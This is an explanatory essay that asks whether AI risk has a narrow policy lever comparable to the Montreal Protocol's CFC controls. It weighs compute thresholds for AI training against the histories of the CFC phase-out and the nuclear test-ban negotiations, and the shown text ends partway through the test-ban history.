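# Whether AI risk has a bounded policy lever comparable to the CFC phase-out

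## What a bounded policy lever is

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, initially covered eight chemicals. The UN Environment Programme's *Annex A* lists them: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) has a similarly short list. In it the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed not to set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water.

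Climate change has no such list. Burning coal, oil and gas is the main source of the carbon dioxide that warms the planet, and fossil fuels made up 86% of the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* explains that this measure inflates their share because it counts the energy in the fuel before it reaches a power station or an engine, and much of that energy escapes as heat. Even so, a government that wants to cut emissions has to deal with transport, heating, electricity, steelmaking and much else.

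Researchers and officials who worry about advanced AI would like to know whether most of the danger has a narrow source. If it does, governments could control that source and leave the rest of AI alone. The danger may instead come from so many uses of so many systems that no short list could cover them.

A *bounded lever* is a policy action on a narrow, nameable target, such as one product or activity, that outsiders can check and that removes most of a given harm. Its opposite is an *economy-wide demand*, a policy aim that requires changes in most sectors. "Bounded" describes only the target, so a bounded lever may still take years to negotiate and cost a great deal to carry out. It may also leave related harms in place. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with fallout from nuclear tests but did not remove the weapons themselves.

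### The five tests

Five tests help to tell whether a target can support a bounded lever.

The target has to be *definable*, so that two honest readers of the rule would agree on what it covers. A pub can refuse to serve anyone under 18, but it could hardly enforce a rule against serving immature people.

A bounded policy lever has to be checkable by someone other than the person under the rule. For example, a parking warden can read the time on a ticket, but nobody can verify a driver's promise to park considerately.

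A bounded policy lever should be *concentrated* in few hands. For example, a city that wants fluoride in its drinking water adds it at the waterworks instead of asking every household to add it.

A bounded policy lever should target something people can give up without much hardship. Most people would switch paint brands if they learned theirs was poisonous, but few would turn off their heating in winter.

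Finally, the target has to *stay tied to the harm*. A stadium that bans glass bottles prevents injuries only until spectators start throwing cans.

A government can enforce a rule if the rule's target is definable, checkable and concentrated. Its willingness to do so depends largely on the cost, and whether enforcement helps depends on how closely the target is tied to the harm. These tests can conflict. For example, a very exact definition is easy to apply, but it also makes clear what the rule doesn't cover, and a substitute just outside the definition may do the same damage.

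### Proxies, prohibitions and triggers

Legislators often cannot regulate a harm directly because nobody can measure it in time. The police cannot measure how badly someone is about to drive, so drink-driving laws limit blood alcohol. Blood alcohol is a *proxy*, something measurable that a rule controls because the harm is hard to measure.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, discusses the drawbacks of using a proxy. It defines a threshold as a rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Because most risks rise gradually, any sharp line will treat near-identical cases differently. A threshold also gives weight to whatever people can measure, which may not be what matters most. Bommasani and colleagues still regard thresholds as necessary, and they suggest asking when a quantity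 first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, they cite an AI policy in New York and note that a rule may have little effect if a company alone decides whether the rule covers it.

A line of this kind can be a *prohibition*, which forbids whatever crosses it, or a *trigger*, which only imposes duties on whatever crosses it. US law, for example, prohibits the sale of products for children of 12 and under if any accessible part contains more than 100 parts per million of lead. An example of a trigger is the $250 billion in assets at which a US bank comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, though it may keep growing. Both examples are from Bommasani and colleagues.

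A prohibition needs a more accurate proxy than a trigger does, because a prohibition that catches a harmless case stops something useful, while a trigger that catches one only causes unnecessary paperwork. But a trigger reduces harm only through the duties it sets off, and if those are weak, it may achieve little beyond giving the government information.

### The AI risks at issue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than a hundred experts contributed, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Three kinds of harm within those groups matter here.

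*Loss of control* means that AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. *Catastrophic misuse* means that people deliberately use AI to cause damage on a very large scale, for example with a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. *Diffuse social and economic harm* builds up from ordinary use by very large numbers of people, and includes lost jobs, weakened critical thinking and over-reliance on automated advice.

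A single lever doesn't have to address all of these risks. A limit on the largest AI models would not obviously affect a fraudster who writes scam messages with a small, old one, but it could still be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe. Fraud with AI already has victims, whereas arguments about loss of control rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The fifth test is therefore hard to apply to loss of control, because nobody can plot past catastrophes against a proposed target to see how closely they correlate.

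### Training, inference and chips

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Training* sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model examples, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. *Inference* is running the trained model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

Training work is measured in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations over the whole process, while a computer's speed is the number it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest training run in its mid-2026 figures,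 for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 2.6 million chip-weeks, or 100,000 A100s running at full speed for half a year.

*AI chips* are processors for training and running large models, and developers usually install them by the thousand in data centers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one copy afterwards takes only a few. Serving millions of users at once takes many more chips than running one copy, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that inference, or running trained models, takes up most of the world's AI computing.

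An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest such models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer cannot recall the weights after release, and users can remove safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

### Why compute became the main candidate

AI developers need data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the best-known case that governments should focus on compute.

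One is that compute matters a great deal to what the most advanced models can do. They report that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Developers paid for the increase because more compute produced better models. Research on *scaling laws* had found that a basic measure of a model's error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, although skill at a particular task can improve suddenly and is harder to predict.

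The other part is that governments can get hold of compute, for which the authors give four reasons.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 high-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building, cooling equipment and permits. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing.

Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them for almost nothing once they are published. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

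It is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, while there is no comparable way to count talent.

And it comes from a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

The authors rated the other inputs, and the finished model, in the same way:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
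| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the contrast is plausible and explains why they would intervene before a model exists. Regulators would struggle to find every copy of a finished model, particularly if it had been stolen or publicly released. Some dangers also do not depend on how widely a model is used, because a single user who obtained the design of a new pathogen could pass it on. The authors note that governments already control inputs where misuse could be severe, such as nuclear materials and the precursors of chemical weapons.

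The four properties suggest that compute meets three of the five tests, because it is definable, checkable and concentrated. They do not settle whether the world could tolerate limits on compute, or show how closely compute tracks the harm. The case for that last test relies on the link between compute and capability, and compute is a rather remote proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, with training compute one step further away. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's error, that lower error tends to go with greater capability, and that a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong aims. Each of these links is loose. For example, refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, though they usually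 add only about 1% to the total.

Heim and Koessler therefore favour compute as a trigger, which a developer can estimate before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. They would first use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards to require. Barnett describes a policy under which states would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute. For this to work, he says, training dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model developers can train below the limit must remain safe.

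Both conditions could fail over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines methods that might spread one training run over many scattered sites, with connections thousands of times slower than those inside a modern data center. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer during inference, where a limit on training does not apply. Sastry and colleagues anticipated some of this in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), writing that cheaper and more decentralized training makes compute "somewhat less governable" each year. They also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet tried many of the proposals in practice.

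## The CFC phase-out under the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) hardly react with anything near the ground. Refrigerator makers adopted them because earlier coolants could catch fire or poison people, and other manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine. A chlorine atom survives its reaction with ozone, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

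Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Their first serious attempt to deal with CFCs came earlier, in the United States, and had a much narrower target.

### The 1978 aerosol ban

US production of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, peaked at 376,000 tonnes in 1974. Spray cans accounted for 56% of it, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988).

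After news reports about the ozone layer, many American consumers switched to pumps and to sprays with other propellants before the government acted. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that American demand for aerosols fell by more than half. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFC propellants in all but essential products. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the exemptions, which included some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, insecticides and aircraft maintenance sprays. EPA (1993) estimated that the ban had cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95%.

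The aerosol ban was easy to define, easy to check in shops and cheap, since other ways of spraying deodorant already existed. Its weakness was that it did not cover car air conditioners, even though a kilogram of CFC-12 leaking from them destroys as much ozone as a kilogram from cans of hairspray.

International sales figures show how much this mattered. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) has published them by use in *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). Added together, in thousands of tonnes, they come to:

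| | 1976 | 1982 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 432 | 208 | 225 |
| All other uses | 318 | 391 | 582 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 807 |

CFC sales for aerosols halved, and total sales fell by a fifth up to 1982. But sales of CFC-11 for closed-cell foam, the kind that insulates buildings and refrigerators, tripled between 1976 and 1987, and sales of CFC-12 for cooling rose by about 70%. By 1987 total sales were higher than in 1976.

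These figures do not isolate the effect of the American ban, because they also cover many other countries, most of which did less. The European Community reduced its aerosol use by only 30% from the 1976 level. The ban did not cause the growth in foam and cooling. It gained about a decade, and without it the 1987 total would presumably have been even higher.

EPA had planned to decide in 1979 whether to control coolants and other uses as well. It announced in 1980 that it was considering further limits, but the Reagan administration had little interest in them at first. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC aerosols too. As Sunstein points out, this would have cost Americans almost nothing, because the United States had already banned them, while Britain would have had to give up a valuable business. European governments had agreed not to add production capacity,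 which left existing plants free to run. Each side wanted the world to adopt what it had already done at home, and the talks made no progress through 1984.

### What the treaty counts

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Two years later, on 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They left the uses of CFCs alone and limited the supply of the chemicals themselves. The list, from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), fits in a small table:

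| Group | Chemical | Ozone-depletion potential |
|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 |

*Ozone-depletion potential* is the amount of ozone a kilogram of a chemical destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. A note under the Protocol's list of controlled chemicals describes the values as estimates that the parties will revise. Halon-2402 initially had no estimate, and the copy in the *Official Journal of the European Communities* (1988) has the words "to be determined" in place of a number. Governments had therefore agreed to control this chemical before they agreed how harmful it was.

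Each country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results within each group. A country that makes 10 tonnes less CFC-11 can therefore make 12.5 tonnes more CFC-113 without changing its group total, but it cannot offset an increase in halons with a cut in CFCs.

The limits apply to both a country's *production*, which excludes whatever it destroys by an approved method, and its *consumption*, which is production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 10 tonnes of it and imports 20 tonnes of CFC-113. Its weighted production is 100 tonnes. The imports count as 20 × 0.8 = 16 tonnes, so its consumption is 100 + 16 − 10 = 106 weighted tonnes.

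Consumption in this sense depends little on how people use the gas. A tonne in a warehouse counts the same as a tonne in a factory's cooling system, so officials need figures only from producers and customs offices and don't have to find out how much has leaked from refrigerators. The Protocol limits both production and consumption. A limit on consumption alone would have let a country keep making CFCs for export, and countries without CFC factories would have had nothing to do under a limit on production alone.

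The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside manufactured products, so CFC-12 shipped in drums counts towards a country's imports but the CFC-12 inside a refrigerator does not. This spared customs officers from estimating the gas in every appliance, but it also left out the large quantities already inside equipment and foam, which would go on leaking for decades.

Counting supply worked because there were few suppliers. In 1978 EPA named only five US producers of these gases: Allied Chemical, DuPont, Kaiser Aluminum, Pennwalt and Racon. The users were far more numerous and varied. To estimate the cost of the treaty, EPA hired engineers to study rigid foam, flexible foam, car air conditioning, refrigeration, hospital sterilizers, solvents, and civilian and military fire extinguishers, among other things. It considered auctions, fees and bans on particular uses,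 and concluded that quotas for producers and importers were the most straightforward way to meet the limits. But scarcity would raise the price of CFCs and give the producers a windfall, which EPA put at $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. The windfall might even tempt them to delay substitutes, so EPA suggested adding a fee.

### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The United States had wanted a 95% cut in CFCs, and the European Community had wanted a freeze. They settled on a freeze at 1986 levels from July 1989, a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. Halons would stay at their 1986 level from 1992. The 50% cut would come into force automatically unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

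The parties could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They had to commission expert reviews of the science, costs and technology at least every four years, starting in 1990. If they failed to reach a consensus on deeper cuts, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption could impose them on all parties, including those that had voted against them. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and they later brought the date forward. Under UNEP's *Article 2A*, the version now in force, richer countries had to cut production and consumption of the five CFCs by 75% in 1994 and to zero in 1996.

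The list of controlled chemicals also grew, from eight in 1987 to nearly a hundred. This was partly expected, since EPA's 1988 analysis already included growth forecasts for ozone-depleting compounds that the treaty did not control. In 2016 the parties added HFCs, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. The original eight chemicals covered enough of the problem to be worth controlling, and the list continued to match the harm because governments kept revising it.

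Some uses of CFCs had no good replacement in 1996, such as the propellant in asthma inhalers. The parties can permit production for uses that they agree are essential, so they decide together on each exemption instead of leaving it to the company that wants one. They were more lenient with methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that they added to the list later. They allowed exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", and some American strawberry growers kept using it for about a decade after the 2005 phase-out date.

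China and India objected, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let a developing country delay each step by ten years if its annual consumption was and remained below 0.3 kilograms per person. For a country of 100 million people, that limit was 30,000 weighted tonnes a year. Factories could also keep making CFCs for these countries until 2010, in shrinking amounts from 2003.

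The 1987 text contained only a vague promise to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. The parties then set up a fund, which Sunstein says began with $400 million. By 2023 it had paid out more than $4 billion, according to the blog post *Lessons from Ozone*.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of its entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Richer parties could, but they could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption, so the exports counted against their own allowances. The parties also agreed to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and to stop importing those products from non-parties. They would also consider whether they could ban goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any,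 such as electronics cleaned with them. A non-party could avoid the import bans by meeting the treaty's limits and reporting its data.

### What made governments agree

Sunstein thinks the main reason for the treaty's success was that it was a very good deal for the United States. He reproduces EPA's estimates of what Americans stood to gain and lose, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Full treaty | United States acts alone |
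|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Nearly all the estimated benefits come from preventing skin cancer deaths. EPA projected that without controls the world would lose half its ozone layer by 2100, and that this would kill about 3.7 million Americans born before 2075. It valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits by only 2% a year. The cost estimates assume that industry would adopt CFC-saving methods quickly.

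These assumptions are debatable, and the discount rate matters most. But even at 6%, the value of avoided cancer deaths alone was about 12 times the cost. EPA also estimated that just freezing CFC use would bring benefits of $3,314 billion at a cost of $7 billion. So most of the gain came from preventing several more decades of growth in CFC use, and the cuts added comparatively little.

The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Sunstein therefore concludes that ozone was not a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does best by leaving the effort to others, so nobody makes it. He contrasts ozone with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for which prominent estimates put America's costs well above its benefits.

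EPA finished its analysis in August 1988, almost a year after the treaty was signed and four months after President Reagan ratified it, so these exact figures cannot have persuaded anyone to negotiate. Sunstein has better evidence in an earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. A senior participant described that study as a major break in the dispute within the administration. EPA's table is best read as a record of what American officials broadly believed.

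It is also hard to explain the phase-out by its payoffs alone, without its narrowness. Costs were low partly because a few companies could replace a few chemicals. Still, if costs had been ten times higher, the benefits would have been 17 times the costs, so the United States had good reason to accept a much broader and more expensive policy than the one it got. The payoffs explain why it wanted a treaty, but not how governments could carry one out without policing every foam factory and repair shop.

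The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on *leakage*, the danger that production simply moves to countries outside an agreement. Some of the projections in Sunstein's own article support him:

| Projected ozone loss | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Full treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed the damage for some decades and then suffered nearly all of it. It needed other countries to act too, particularly the developing countries whose use of CFCs was about to grow. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, also warned that other manufacturers might relocate to countries that had not signed.

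The trade limits reduced this danger. As more producers joined the treaty, a country outside it had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell goods that contained them. It is difficult to know how many countries joined for this reason. Every country has now joined, so there are no holdouts to compare them with, and the prospect of money from the fund also encouraged countries to join.

Barrett's explanation also depends on CFCs having been used in a limited range of products. Customs officers can stop a drum of CFC-12, and governments can list refrigerators and air conditioners. If CFCs had gone into almost everything that countries trade, the parties could have cut off outsiders only by giving up most trade with them.

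### Whether substitutes were ready

The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) reproduces comments by Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy. Parson says the advances that proved alternatives to CFCs workable all came after the political decision to cut CFCs by 50%. In his view, companies made the effort because they could see the cuts coming. He considers the popular account that Montreal was easy because industry already had a replacement simply wrong.

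The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that Parson was overstating his case. DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading alternative coolant, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 other patents around the time of the treaty. The same blog post quotes an anonymous lawyer who worked for a car-parts trade association in 1987. He recalled that the industry knew substitutes existed, expected them to cost more and work slightly worse, and had estimated the cost well before governments signed the treaty.

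Much of this dispute is about what "ready" means. A patent shows only that a chemist can make a substance, not that a factory can make thousands of tonnes of it at a bearable price, or that it is safe to breathe and won't ruin a compressor. Pielke's dates are compatible with Parson's claim if DuPont had a promising candidate in 1980 and no commercial reason to finish developing it. The lawyer's recollection is harder to reconcile with Parson's claim, but it comes from one unnamed person more than 20 years later.

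In August 1988, EPA staff were still uncertain when substitutes for CFCs would arrive. In their analysis, they warned that the country would struggle to make even the 20% cut due in 1993 if industry was slow to reduce its CFC use and the substitutes came two years late. If industry responded well, a delay would hardly matter, because most of the early savings could come from cheaper measures, such as recovering coolant when garages serviced cars and wasting less solvent in factories.

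This suggests that the first cuts did not require finished substitutes, whereas the later phase-out did. The treaty began with reductions industry could probably manage by being careful, and tightened once better chemicals were on the way. Parson seems to be right on the main point, that nobody in 1987 could have shown that the world could do without CFCs altogether.

DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs in 1986, and the threat of regulation only partly explains why. Sunstein attributes the change partly to progress on substitutes and partly to concern about public opinion. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasize profit, since CFCs were becoming less lucrative and international rules offered DuPont and a few other companies a new and better market. The head of DuPont's Freon division spoke in 1988 of an opportunity for a "billion-pound market".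 Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), accepts that regulation pushed companies to innovate but argues that they did more than comply. Governments needed someone to develop and sell the replacements, so the companies that could do so strongly influenced what was politically possible.

The prospect of CFC cuts made substitutes worth developing, and DuPont was more willing to accept cuts because it might profit from selling the substitutes. It would have been much less willing to support a rule that applied only to American companies, since foreign competitors could have kept selling cheap CFCs.

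### Was the lever found narrow or made so?

Governments benefited from some circumstances that diplomats could not have arranged. CFCs are specific molecules that a laboratory can identify. They have no significant natural source, and few companies had the plants to make them.

But the lever did not look narrow to everyone beforehand. A government that listed the uses of CFCs in 1980 would have found refrigeration, building insulation, cars, electronics and hospitals, and could reasonably have concluded that controlling them would affect nearly the whole economy. The American aerosol ban, by contrast, covered too little. Governments did not agree until 1987 to apply controls at the point in the supply chain where a few companies handled nearly all of the gas. They also chose not to count finished products, and they began with eight chemicals although they knew of more.

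The substitutes had to be made affordable. The expectation of cuts helped turn laboratory candidates into products, which then allowed deeper cuts. This could easily have failed. If no tolerable coolant other than CFCs had been chemically possible, a deadline would not have created one, and *lost in ozone again* is probably right that people would then have chosen refrigeration over the ozone layer. The companies also had other products to sell. DuPont sold many besides CFCs and expected to supply the replacements.

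In 1980, CFCs would have passed three of the five tests (definable, checkable and concentrated), but the cost of a phase-out would have been in doubt. Rejecting a phase-out on those grounds would have been a mistake, though nobody could have known that for certain at the time.

### Smuggling and the CFC-11 mystery

The treaty's accounts rely on what governments report, and governments know only what companies and customs officers tell them. People have evaded this reporting in two different ways.

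The first was smuggling. From 1996 richer countries could no longer make or import new CFCs for ordinary uses, while factories in some poorer countries could go on producing them until 2010. Millions of older American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, which was scarce there but cheap elsewhere. A similar gap now attracts smugglers of AI chips. Many traders passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which are chemically identical and were exempt from the limits.

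According to UNEP's *Vital Ozone Graphics*, illegal trade made up 12% to 20% of world trade in ozone-depleting substances by 1996. An estimate for 2006 put smuggled CFCs at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, worth $25 million to $60 million. The smuggling was a serious problem for customs services, but the tonnage equals only 1% to 2% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in 1986. Much of the smuggled gas came from factories that had reported making it, so smuggling weakened national limits more than it raised total production.

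Unreported production is a greater threat because it never enters the accounts, but scientists had an independent way to detect it. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the globe, so a few remote stations can measure how much the whole atmosphere contains. Researchers can use the rate at which its concentration falls to calculate how much people are still releasing.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or roughly 25%. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leaked CFC-11, which complicated the calculation, but those leaks should not have been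 increasing so sharply. The rise probably came from new production, and the measurements suggested the source was in eastern Asia.

Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues, also in *Nature*, traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the air had been. They estimated that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global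 increase. They could not locate the source of the rest, partly because large areas of the world had no station close enough to detect local emissions.

The extra 13,000 tonnes amounted to less than 4% of the CFC-11 sold in 1986, so the monitoring was sensitive enough to catch a fairly small violation. But it was slow, with about five years between the start of the increase and the first published warning. The air samples could only narrow the source to a region, so inspectors and investigators on the ground had to find the factories.

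China stepped up its inspections after the findings. In 2021 Montzka and his colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average.

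## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1974

Air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11 only after several years. A nuclear explosion in the open air is far easier to detect, because it gives off a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris, or fallout, that the wind carries across borders. Fallout was also the main reason people around the world wanted the tests to stop.

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) cites a survey of baby teeth that found markedly more strontium-90, a radioactive substance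 in fallout, in children born after large-scale testing.

Many opponents of testing also hoped to slow the arms race, since weapons designers have to test new warheads. Governments could end the fallout by stopping only the tests in the open, but to slow the arms race they would also have to stop underground tests, which look much like earthquakes from a distance.

### The Conference of Experts

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to assess whether anyone could police a complete test ban. They saw few problems with detecting tests in the air or under water. For underground tests, they had to rely on seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground.

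The scientists planned to look at the first movement of each vibration. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining over how many stations were needed to monitor a test ban. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships.

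The British expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. All these estimates were based on a single fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in 1957.

The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year and negotiate a ban. After a last rush of tests, all three nuclear powers stopped that autumn.

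### The concealment problem

In January 1959 American negotiators returned with data from new Nevada tests suggesting that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

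Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that a country could make a test harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity. The surrounding rock would flex instead of breaking, and much less of the energy would escape as vibrations. Latter calculated that this method, known as *decoupling*, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

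Soviet delegates accepted the theory but saw no proof that it would work in practice. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to break it.

Decoupling turned out to be difficult. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, supporters of a ban calculated that hiding a 100-kiloton test would take a cavity 150 metres across and two kilometres underground. American engineers planned a cavity for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

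In 1959, however, nobody could have proved the pessimists wrong. Seismology was a small field with hardly any data on nuclear explosions, and opponents of a ban could reasonably ask what would happen if the Soviet Union hid its tests.

### A threshold at magnitude 4.75

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the tests it thought the control posts could detect. The proposal covered tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as far out as instruments could detect them, and underground tests that reached magnitude 4.75 on the seismic scale. Smaller underground tests would remain legal while scientists from both sides looked for ways to lower the threshold.

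The Americans chose magnitude because seismometers measure it fairly directly. A limit on *yield*, the energy a bomb releases, would have required inspectors to convert magnitude into yield, and the conversion depends on the rock and on whether the bomb is in a cavity.

But a limit on magnitude, though easy to check, would have been unfair, and neither side knew this at the time. American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 19 or 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales use later data to show that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan.

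The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that both sides also refrain from smaller tests for some years. Eisenhower agreed in principle. He and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, were to meet in Paris in May to settle the length of this pause and the number of inspections, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane on 1 May.

### Seven inspections or three

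Over the next three years, the two sides argued mainly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor in the Soviet Union:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, no exact number | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10, later 7 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure had some basis in seismology. Burr and Montford explain that 20 inspections would have sampled about a fifth of the unidentified events experts expected each year. Better data then reduced the expected number of such events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15, so the United States could ask for fewer inspections.

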